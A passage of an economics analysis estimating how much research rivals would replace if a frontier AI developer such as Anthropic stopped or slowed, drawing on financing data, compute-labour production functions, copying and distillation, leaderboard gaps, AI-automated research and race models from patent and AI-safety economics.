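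In a market growing this fast, a departing developer's future customers may matter more than its current ones. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times what it was a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). *The Great AI Switching*, a dashboard built on Ramp's data, shows that 65% of companies buying AI for the first time in February 2026 chose Anthropic. Only about a third of Anthropic's customers had used another provider first, so past switching is weak evidence of what most of them would choose if Anthropic were not there.

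### How much of the revenue goes into research

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, Kahn reports. It spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, or about 60 cents for each dollar of revenue. An analyst can estimate how far rivals would replace this kind of spending with the formula:

R_money = (m × r + v) / L

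Here m is the revenue that frontier rivals gain from the leaver's customers, and r is the share of that revenue they add to their research budgets. The term v is how much the leaver's exit changes investors' funding for rivals' research, and L is what the leaver had been spending on research.

Suppose the developer with 30 units of revenue spent 24 on research, with 18 coming from sales and 6 from investors. Rivals gain 24 units of revenue. If they spend 60 per cent of that on research, as Anthropic does on average, and investors give them nothing extra, they add 14.4 units of research spending. Dividing that by the developer's 24 units of research spending gives a rate of 0.60.

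But Anthropic's 60 per cent is an average, and the formula uses the share of *additional* revenue that a rival would spend on research. A rival that already funds all the research its chips and staff allow might save the new revenue, or raise less from investors. If its research spending rose by only a tenth of the new revenue, the rate would be 0.10.

How a customer pays also affects m. When companies buy Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a cost, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If a customer who buys Claude through Google's cloud switched to Gemini there, Google would keep the whole payment instead of a cut. Its gain would be smaller than that payment because it was already earning the cut.

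### Whether money is the limit

The leading developers have had little trouble raising money in 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026), and Anthropic later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised. Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that at the end of June, Anthropic held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

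Anthropic rented expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter, which also suggests that it had cash to spare. A company short of money would probably have waited for cheaper capacity. The rental costs and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

A leading developer could evidently still raise a great deal of money in a bad market. Investors became more nervous in the autumn, and the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the day's losses to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. Two weeks later Anthropic's listing raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, since Anthropic's *Form S-1*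 (2026) also provided for them to sell. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week but stood about 45 per cent above it by 4 December.

Capital may be a tighter limit in later years, or for weaker companies. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's obligations fall due in the 12 months after September, an amount its cash could cover. Williams reckons that Anthropic's annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to meet the rest. Developers also depend on lenders. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that is not on Anthropic's balance sheet. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that most frontier developers carry more debt relative to income than almost any other industry would tolerate.

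When capital is abundant, rivals can already finance every project they expect to pay off. The money freed by an exit then mostly replaces funds they would have raised anyway, or pushes up salaries and chip rents, so r and v are both small.

When capital is tight, a rival may be unable to afford the chips and researchers that are available. Chips would probably be easier to get, since other buyers would also be cutting back. Suppose rivals would put 80 per cent of any new revenue into research, and investors move half of the leaver's 6 units to them. The rate is then (24 × 0.8 + 3) / 24, or about 0.93.

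In late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to be in the abundant case, so if one of them exited, the other two would add little to their research budgets. A smaller developer that cannot raise billions at will might spend nearly everything it gained on research, but it would probably gain much less. Estimating r separately for each rival is therefore better than using one figure for the industry.

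### Investors with a stake in several developers

Some of the capital comes from investors that already fund a competitor. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and also holds shares in Anthropic. If Anthropic left the market, Alphabet would lose the value of those shares and a very large cloud customer, while Gemini would gain users. Whether Alphabet would then spend more on its own research depends on which effect its managers think is larger.

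Amazon promised Anthropic another $25 billion of equity in April 2026, with $5 billion paid upfront, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. If Anthropic exited, Amazon would keep whatever part of the other $20 billion it had not yet paid. It could spend that money on its own models, invest it in another developer or build warehouses, but only the first two uses could count towards v.

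If a developer closed, investors would recover money they had already put in only if cash remained after paying suppliers and lenders. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of obligations suggest that those claims could be large. Shareholders could invest whatever remained in rivals. If the developer paused instead, it would keep its cash, and investors could redirect only the money they had planned to put in later.

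### When an exit frightens investors

An exit can also reduce funding for everyone, which makes v negative. Suppose rivals put only a tenth of their new revenue into research, and worried investors withdraw 8 units of research funding from them. Then v is (2.4 − 8) / 24, or about −0.23.

Investors' response would depend heavily on why the developer left. If it closed because customers would not pay enough, investors would doubt its competitors' revenue too. If it closed because it had found its models too dangerous, investors might expect the whole industry to face regulation or lawsuits. A quarrel among its founders would give investors much less reason to worry about other developers.

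American telecommunications companies went through such a collapse in funding after the boom of the late 1990s. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites figures showing that listed companies' capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. Companies including WorldCom and Global Crossing failed, but partly because of the downturn, so the episode does not show that one exit would start a collapse.

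Marciniak also points out that profitable technology companies pay for much of today's AI investment from their own cash, whereas many of the telecommunications companies relied on debt. Google could keep investing through a panic without outside funding. A developer that relies on loans to build data centres would be more exposed. If a large tenant stopped paying rent, lenders would take losses and might charge other developers more for loans.

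### What an investigator could measure

Spending panels such as Ramp's show which suppliers a company pays each month, so an investigator could follow the departing developer's customers to their next supplier. The investigator would have to weight customers by spending, because a simple count would mostly reflect what small buyers did. Kharazian reports that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from companies in the data. The top 1 per cent of spenders pay a median of $10,200 per employee per month for AI, while the median firm pays $16.32.

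With revenue this concentrated, it might be quicker to ask the largest buyers directly. Oxera describes a retail merger inquiry that surveyed more than 40,000 shoppers. Anthropic has only about 250 customers that spend more than $10 million a year, according to Rijo, and researchers could ask each one where it would take its work if Anthropic stopped or slowed, and how much it would stop buying.

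OpenRouter's daily figures would show a shift sooner, but Nagle and Yue estimate that the site handles just under 1 per cent of the market, and Fradkin notes that its users favour programming and role-play. Fradkin also says that comparing use before and after an event works only if nothing else important happens at the same time and the event itself doesn't draw customers to the site or drive them away. An exit could easily break the second condition if customers came to OpenRouter to look for a replacement. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two best models in June 2026 is an obvious case to examine, although customers could still use older Claude models.

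Funding rounds are harder to interpret because each developer holds few and plans them months ahead. An investigator should compare the amount and valuation of a rival's next round with the terms under discussion before the exit, not with the previous round, since valuations were rising anyway. Share prices react faster. If Alphabet's shares rose on the news while chip makers' held steady, investors would seem to expect replacement, but a fall in both would suggest fear. Other news can also move share prices. SpaceXAI's owner lost value in November after the Democrats' election victory, a loss Kharazian links to Musk's ties to the Trump administration.

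All these sources track money moving to rivals. To find r, the investigator needs to check the rivals' own accounts, particularly to see whether their research spending rose above its earlier trend in the quarters after the exit.

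## Turning chips and staff into capability

In the worked examples above, rivals obtained 80 per cent of a departing developer's chips and 32 per cent of its staff's work. How much of its research they would replace depends on how well the extra chips make up for the missing staff. The effect on capability also depends on how much of the developer's work rivals were already duplicating, and how much they were copying.

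### A production function for research

Economists use a production function to describe how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard one to AI research:

F = (w × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − w) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here F is research effort, K is research compute, L is researchers' labour, and w is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company with plenty of chips can manage with few researchers. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either makes the other less useful. At 0, the company needs them in fixed proportions. At 1, the formula becomes K^w × L^(1 − w).

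Suppose a company has one unit each of compute and staff, weighted equally, and doubles its compute without hiring anyone. Its research effort rises by 47 per cent if σ is 3, by 41 per cent if σ is 1, and by only 17 per cent if σ is 0.2. When σ is 3, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is 2/3, and 2 to that power is 1.59. The average of 1.59 and 1 is 1.29, and 1.29 to the power of 1.5 is 1.47, which gives the 47 per cent rise. With ten times the original compute, effort would be 4.7 times as high if σ is 3 but only 1.19 times as high if σ is 0.2, and in that case more chips would add almost nothing.

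The same function gives a replacement rate for research effort. In the table, the leaver had 25 of the industry's 100 units each of compute and labour. The rivals count as one company with the other 75 units of each, and compute and labour have equal weight.

| What rivals obtain from the leaver | R if σ is 3 | R if σ is 1 | R if σ is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the chips and 32% of the labour | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
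| 80% of the chips and no labour | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| No chips and 32% of the labour | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The elasticity makes little difference in the first row because the rivals' mix of inputs hardly changes. They go from 75 units of each to 95 of compute and 83 of labour. It would matter more if a single company, such as Google, received most of the chips and few of the people. When the changes are small and the rivals use much the same mix of inputs as the leaver, a weighted average is accurate enough:

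R_research ≈ w × R_chips + (1 − w) × R_staff

The weight then matters more than the elasticity. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the weight on compute at about 0.67. They assume that a company minimising its costs divides its research budget according to how much a little more of each input would add. They guess that compute takes between 59 and 75 per cent of that budget, and use the middle of the range. With their weight, the rate in the first row rises to about 0.64. But frontier developers can't hire as many top researchers as they would like, even at millions of dollars a year, so their spending on staff may understate what another good researcher would add. If it does, the weight on compute should be lower.

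### Whether chips can stand in for researchers

For a long time, anyone who needed a value for σ had to use an estimate from another industry. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, quotes Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Whitfill and Wu produced a first estimate from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

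Whitfill and Wu estimate how easily chips can replace staff by looking at how companies respond to prices. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will shift heavily towards chips. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu first measured K as plain research compute and found a σ of 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes.

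Whitfill and Wu then counted the near-frontier experiments a company can run, instead of its chips, by dividing research compute by training compute. A training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers need to test it at close to the size of the company's best models, and each test takes more compute as those models grow. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

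Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if they were replacing people with chips. But the best models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured by the price of these experiments, the companies were spending a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

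Whitfill and Wu point out that if plain compute were the right measure, as in the first version, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed σ, yet it brought the estimate down to about zero. The second version has weaker data. They took one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption. They concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much.

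The ratio is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. The two figures may differ partly because they use different definitions of training. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts also include operations and product staff, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements. The first estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards only. It falls to 0.89 with another way of calculating compute prices, which would make chips and researchers mild complements. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every variant.

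A very low σ for plain chips is hard to reconcile with the industry's growth. Developers have increased their compute much faster than their staff for over a decade. If the two were strong complements, developers would have run out of people to use the chips and stopped buying more. This objection is weaker for near-frontier experiments, whose number has probably grown much less.

Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that the best test would be for a company to give its teams random amounts of labour and compute. An easier test would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a σ of 0.61 and a range from 0 to 0.83. But he took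 these values from existing economic models, where they describe how well AI workers can replace human workers, not how well researchers can replace experiments.

Until someone runs such a test, an analyst can calculate R with a σ of 0.2 and again with 2.5. If the two answers are close, as in the first row of the table, the dispute doesn't matter for that case.

### Duplicated and copied discoveries

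More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress, because laboratories sometimes duplicate each other's experiments. Whitfill and Wu account for this by making progress proportional to F^λ, where λ is 1 if no effort is duplicated and lower if some is.

Suppose λ is 0.5 across the industry. If a quarter of all research effort disappears, the pace of progress falls by 13 per cent, because the square root of 0.75 is 0.87. If rivals replace 55 per cent of the missing effort, the pace falls by about 6 per cent. They have replaced 57 per cent of the lost pace, so duplication roughly halves the slowdown but barely changes the replacement rate. The real value of λ is unknown. Tadepalli explains that researchers cannot use growth figures to separate duplication from the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find.

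Copying makes the loss larger, because the remaining developers also lose discoveries they would have copied. For example, five developers might each make ten discoveries a year and soon learn of one another's. If all five independently make the same six discoveries and each makes four of its own, the industry has 26 different discoveries. Losing one developer leaves 22. That is a fall of 15 per cent, less than the developer's one-fifth share.

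Now suppose all 50 discoveries are different, but each developer makes only six of its ten without help. Each of the other four builds on something it learned from a different rival. If one developer leaves, the industry loses that developer's ten discoveries and one more from each of the remaining four developers. The total falls from 50 to 36, or by 28 per cent.

Other developers have clearly copied some advances quickly. OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several developers produced their own within months of its release, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Some of these followers may already have been pursuing the same idea, so part of what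 looks like copying may have been independent work.

These spillovers run in both directions. According to Epoch AI, large developers read the academic literature and can copy small competitors, especially those that release open models. Researchers also move between large and small developers in both directions. A leader's exit would therefore slow its followers, but a follower's exit could also slow the leaders somewhat. Some of the knowledge comes from outside the industry. Ho and Whitfill note that OpenAI often draws on academic work and that language models use a technique inspired by computer vision research. Those sources would remain available whichever developer stopped.

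### How far ahead the leaders are

A lead can mean a difference in test scores on one date, or the time a rival needs to match a score the leader has already reached. If the leader stops or slows, the resulting delay in AI progress depends on that catch-up time, but test scores are easier to find.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) used ratings from LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On this kind of scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them. From July 2024 to September 2026, the best model's lead over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 per cent, and its lead over the fiftieth by 66 per cent. Several of the top models may come from one company, but the number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader also grew to 2.4 times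 its earlier level.

Developers caught up most in the categories where they were furthest behind. When a company released a new model, it improved by 4.8 points more in a category, such as mathematics or creative writing, for every additional 10 points by which it had trailed there. Raman and colleagues checked that random noise in the ratings did not explain the pattern, but they do not claim that competition caused it.

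The gap between a rival and the leader can shrink in points but stay the same in months. If the leader gains 20 points a month and a rival is 60 points behind, the rival trails by three months. If the leader's pace falls to 10 points a month and the gap falls to 30 points, the rival still trails by three months. Voters may also miss differences that appear only in long or specialized work.

Among American developers, leads are short enough that the first place keeps changing hands. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a law-review essay, count four companies with a credible claim to the best model at some point in the previous two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. In November, Anthropic's record on Epoch AI's capability index stood 5 points above OpenAI's earlier one. Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected allow a rough conversion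 into months:

- The index rises by about 4.5 points whenever effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, doubles.
- Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year.
- Together these imply a gain of about 17 points a year, so 5 points is about three and a half months of progress.

The estimate uses growth rates from earlier years, and the lead would be shorter in months if progress has since sped up.

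Chinese and open models, which overlap heavily, are further behind. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models by six or seven months on hacking tests. Goldstein and Salib put the usual lag of open models at about six months, though their source dates from 2024. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that this lag had stayed roughly constant. It thought the gap between Chinese and American developers was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips.

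All these comparisons use released models, so they understate the research lead of a company that holds back its best model. They may also understate how far behind a follower is if it tunes its model to well-known tests.

### What followers would copy without a leader

Goldstein and Salib argue that a large budget gives a leader little lasting protection. They write that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. They reason that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, and that ability rises slowly with compute, so a company that accepts a slightly weaker model needs far less compute. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, while DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, for just over $5 million in late 2024.

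At the rate Goldstein and Salib cite, training costs fall by only about 40 per cent in six months and take two years to fall to an eighth. A follower that is six months behind and spends a small fraction of the leader's budget must therefore save much of the money by accepting a weaker model or by copying. The $5 million also leaves out the research that came before the final training run. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that once somebody has done the research, anyone can repeat the result for about $5 million. This supports their argument about monopoly, but if the leader has gone, another company has to do the next piece of research before anyone can repeat it.

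Epoch AI examined whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or learning from the leaders' models. It doubted that these companies would invent methods faster than the leaders, since the richest developers can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. A company that copies needs to do less research, but it still has to work out which methods matter and then train a model, which might take three months while the leader keeps advancing.

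The third route, often called distillation, helps followers most. A developer has a strong model write many answers and trains its own model on them. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition. A somewhat smaller model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 per cent, and a much smaller one scored 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

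Followers could keep distilling a paused leader's last model as long as the leader sold access to it, but they would eventually learn nothing new from it. If the leader withdrew the model, they would have to turn to another. They would still have a strong model to learn from as long as at least one of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept going, so losing one leader would hurt followers much less than losing all three.

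Some followers could also do more research of their own. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) already use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. But Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined, so the other large developers would have to provide most of any replacement at the frontier.

Rivals' ability to catch up with fewer resources mainly shortens the delay that comes from losing the leader's head start. If rivals match the leader's last model on the day it stops, but progress is a fifth slower from then on, a capability that the leader would have reached in 24 months still takes 30.

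### When AI does much of the research

Developers increasingly use their own models as researchers. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from below 1 per cent in February. According to Tadepalli, the company divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check individual tasks.

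METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to examine the effect on progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

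Models that can do AI research could ease the shortage of staff, because a company with enough chips could run more copies of a model instead of hiring people away from a competitor. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected "one massive binding constraint, which is human time" to disappear once models could do the work.

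How far AI eases the shortage depends on how many research tasks still need a person. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do some of the tasks, people must do the rest, and the tasks are complements. The table uses his formula with σ at 0.61. Every task initially receives the same amount of work, then the AI workforce doubles while the human staff stays the same. The last column compares research effort under an unlimited AI workforce with what the same people could do alone.

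| Share of tasks AI can do | Rise in research effort when the AI workforce doubles | Upper limit with unlimited AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 17% | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 36% | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 84% | about 370 times |

Extra AI workers are a weak replacement for missing people at 26 per cent, but at 90 per cent they can do almost everything that new staff would have done. The limits depend heavily on σ. At 26 per cent, the limit is 1.35 times if σ is 0 and 5.9 times if σ is 0.83. If the first row is based on Anthropic's figure, it also overstates the current position, because people still supervised the work that Claude led.

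As AI takes over more tasks, the weight on compute in the formula for R_research moves towards 1 and the replacement rate for research approaches the rate for chips. In the earlier example, the rate would be near 0.80 if the developer that stopped released its chips in a scarce market, and near 0 if it kept them. Where its staff went would matter much less. Anthropic's figure went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so an estimate that treats researchers as the main limit could soon be out of date. As with data centres, only the AI workers that rivals added because the developer stopped would count as replacement.

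Those workers would compete for chips with experiments and customers. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute any laboratory uses to run AI researchers. Good judgement may also be scarce. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026) moved AI research agents from ordinary workstation chips to eight H100s. Their papers did not improve, and the average score from an automated reviewer slipped from 4.51 to 4.26. The researchers concluded that the agents' weakness was in designing experiments. Models have improved since then, but a rival with poor judgement could still waste many of its extra chips.

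Time also limits research. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A rival with plenty of AI workers could therefore make only limited progress during a pause of a few months.

Automated AI research may also extend the leaders' advantage. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to gain more from it than their competitors because they can run more copies of better models, and says they could pull away even if the gap in compute stays the same. If a leader doubled its pace while its rivals did not, each month of its work would equal two of theirs. If it then stopped or slowed, they would have to replace that work with weaker AI models doing the research.

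Progress might eventually accelerate without any growth in chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and they think the figure has been rising. The conditions for such an acceleration hold in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability.

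Such an acceleration would bring every capability nearer. The leader's head start would then account for more of the total delay, and the replacement rate for less, as with the nearer capabilities in the earlier table of delays.

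## Would rivals speed up, carry on or slow down too?

A rival with the chips, staff and money to expand after a developer stopped might still choose not to. It could keep to its existing plans, or slow down because it faced less competition. Shortages limit how much rivals can speed up but not how much they can slow down, so the estimates for chips, staff and money only set a ceiling on the replacement rate. Rivals' goals determine how far below that ceiling the rate falls and whether it is negative.

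### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two companies' efforts strategic substitutes if one company does more when the other does less, and strategic complements if it also does less. The outputs in the earlier Cournot example were substitutes, because when one of four equal firms stopped making its 20 units, each of the others made 5 more. Military budgets are often complements, because a country can safely spend less when its neighbour does.

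Let b_i be the change in rival i's research for each unit of change in the research of the developer that stops or slows. It is negative for substitutes and positive for complements, and it is 0 for a rival that carries on as planned. The replacement rate is then:

R = −(b_1 + b_2 + … + b_n)

In the Cournot example b is −0.25 for each of the three remaining firms, so R is 0.75. If three AI developers each cut their research by a tenth of a unit for every unit that a fourth gave up, R would be −0.30. Rivals can also react in opposite directions. If one of the three had a b of −0.4 and the other two each had a b of 0.1, R would be 0.20.

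### Patent races

Economists have studied such reactions mostly in models of patent races, where a small change in the assumptions can reverse the sign of b. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, several companies each make a single investment in research. A larger investment gives a company a better chance of success in any given month, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption in 1980, so that companies pay for research month by month until one of them wins.

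Write V for the prize, x for what a company spends, h for its chance of success in any month and a for its rivals' combined chance. If companies value later money as highly as money now, a company's expected profit is:

Loury: V × h/(a + h) − x

Lee and Wilde: (V × h − x)/(a + h)

The fraction h/(a + h) is the company's chance of winning. In Lee and Wilde's version, x is monthly spending and the race lasts 1/(a + h) months on average. Suppose four equal companies compete, h rises with the square root of spending, and one company leaves. Solving for the spending that maximizes each remaining company's profit gives these replacement rates:

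| When companies pay | R for research spending | R for the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start (Loury) | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Every month until one of them wins (Lee and Wilde) | −0.39 | −0.20 |

In Loury's version, the remaining companies invest more when there are fewer competitors, because an extra dollar is more likely to decide the race. In Lee and Wilde's version, each company spends more slowly. A race with fewer competitors lasts longer, so a high monthly budget costs more in total, and a rival is less likely to win next month.

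A frontier developer's costs resemble both versions. Anthropic's multi-year computing contracts are closer to Loury's single investment, and its short-term rentals are closer to a monthly expense. Neither version fits closely, because no single discovery ends the competition in AI, and a developer that loses the lead can regain it with its next model. The table does show that the rate can be well below 1 even when the remaining companies invest more, because diminishing returns limit them to replacing only about a quarter of the lost pace.

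In Loury's model, a company's response also depends on its share of the total chance of success. When a rival cuts back a little, a company with less than half invests more, while one with more than half invests less because it is already likely to win. A dominant leader might therefore invest less when a smaller competitor slows down, while the other small competitors invest more.

### When going faster is dangerous

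In a patent race, a company that loses has only wasted its money. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race that can also end in disaster for everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. More safety makes a team slower, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0, the team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

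If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took any more care, the runner-up would cut its own precautions and overtake it.

Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and wins with a speed of 0.8. If the runner-up withdraws, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5, which lowers its speed to 0.5. If the leader withdraws instead, the runner-up, which had taken no precautions, is 0.3 ahead of its only rival. It then chooses a safety level of 0.3 and slows from 0.8 to 0.5. In both cases the team left in front slows down when a rival withdraws, so the teams' efforts are complements.

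The opposite can happen if the leader was far ahead. A team with a capability of 2.0 could take full precautions against rivals at 0.8 and 0.75, since neither could catch it. If it left, those two would be almost level, and the new leader would choose a safety level of only 0.05. So a careful developer with a large lead could start a race by leaving. But the model holds capability fixed, so rivals can speed up only by taking less care, not by taking over the leaver's chips or staff.

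A newer model lets companies decide how much computing power to put into research. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an earlier arrival improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of them all. Let Π be the prize, B the value that each company has even if it loses, and N the number of companies. When one of several evenly matched companies slows down a little, the others also slow down if

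Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. The slowdown improves the rivals' odds of winning, which has two effects. They already expect to win more, so a further improvement adds proportionally less to what they have. But speed also changes a company's odds most when its chance of winning is near one half, and companies in a large field start well below that. The condition determines which effect is larger.

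For rivals to slow down, the prize has to be worth more than three times B with three companies and more than 15 times B with five. Restraint by one of five similar developers would therefore probably lead the others to speed up a little. In Gan's main example, which has three companies and a prize of exactly three times B, rivals don't react to a small slowdown, but they respond to a large one by slowing down too, though by less.

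An exit has a different effect in the model because it reduces the number of companies, N. Gan calculates that each company would put 95 per cent of its computing power into research with four companies, 50 per cent with three and 11 per cent with two. If one of four left, the other three would cut their combined research computing by more than the departing company had used, and R would be about −1.4. The calculation assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. Each of the three remaining companies is then responsible for a larger share of the danger and takes more care. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, competitive pressure is greatest with three companies, so one exit from a group of four would make the others do more research.

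Gan fitted the model to a scenario in which racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the size of these reactions depends on a very pessimistic assumption. Developers that think the danger is negligible would not have this reason to slow down.

### Reacting to what rivals can see

In these models, companies choose their effort once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) discusses older models in which companies watch one another's progress and one that falls behind may become discouraged. If the leader stopped, a company that had given up on catching it might start trying again, which would raise R. A company that was level with the one that stopped has less reason to speed up, because it has lost its closest competitor.

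The same work allows for a delay before rivals can see what a company has developed internally. In AI, they usually can't see this until the company releases a product. Rivals would be slow to react to a pause they couldn't see. They might also doubt a public announcement, since a company could claim to have paused and keep training. Gan reports a related result from a two-company model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make a shared slowdown harder to sustain.

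*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Their choices depended on what the opponent had done before and on who was ahead, and players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The researchers could reproduce this pattern with a few simple strategies that respond to the opponent's behaviour. Players who answer restraint with restraint are treating it as a complement. But these players were individuals in a simplified game, and they didn't face a company's pressure to satisfy shareholders and keep its data centres in use.

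### What drug companies do when a rival fails

Drug development offers better evidence about companies, because a firm that abandons a clinical trial usually does so publicly while its competitors are running their own. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed 10,639 drug projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. These trials are usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Among projects of the same age and aimed at the same disease, Krieger compared those whose companies had recently learned of a competitor's failure with those whose companies had not. The table shows how much more likely a company was to abandon its own project in the two quarters after the news.

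| The competitor's failed drug | Change in the rate at which others abandoned projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Rose by about 18 per cent |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No clear change on average |

A competitor's failure leaves more customers for the companies that remain, but it also suggests that similar drugs won't work. The second effect was evidently stronger. Krieger found no rise in abandoned projects during the three quarters before the news of a failure, which makes it less likely that the projects were failing together for some other reason.

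Even so, most competitors carried on. Companies abandoned about 1.2 per cent of projects in an average quarter, so doubling that rate for two quarters would stop two to three extra projects in every hundred. Krieger roughly estimates that this kind of learning removed 3.7 per cent of the total time that phase II projects would otherwise have been active. Companies with drugs in the final stage of trials reacted less.

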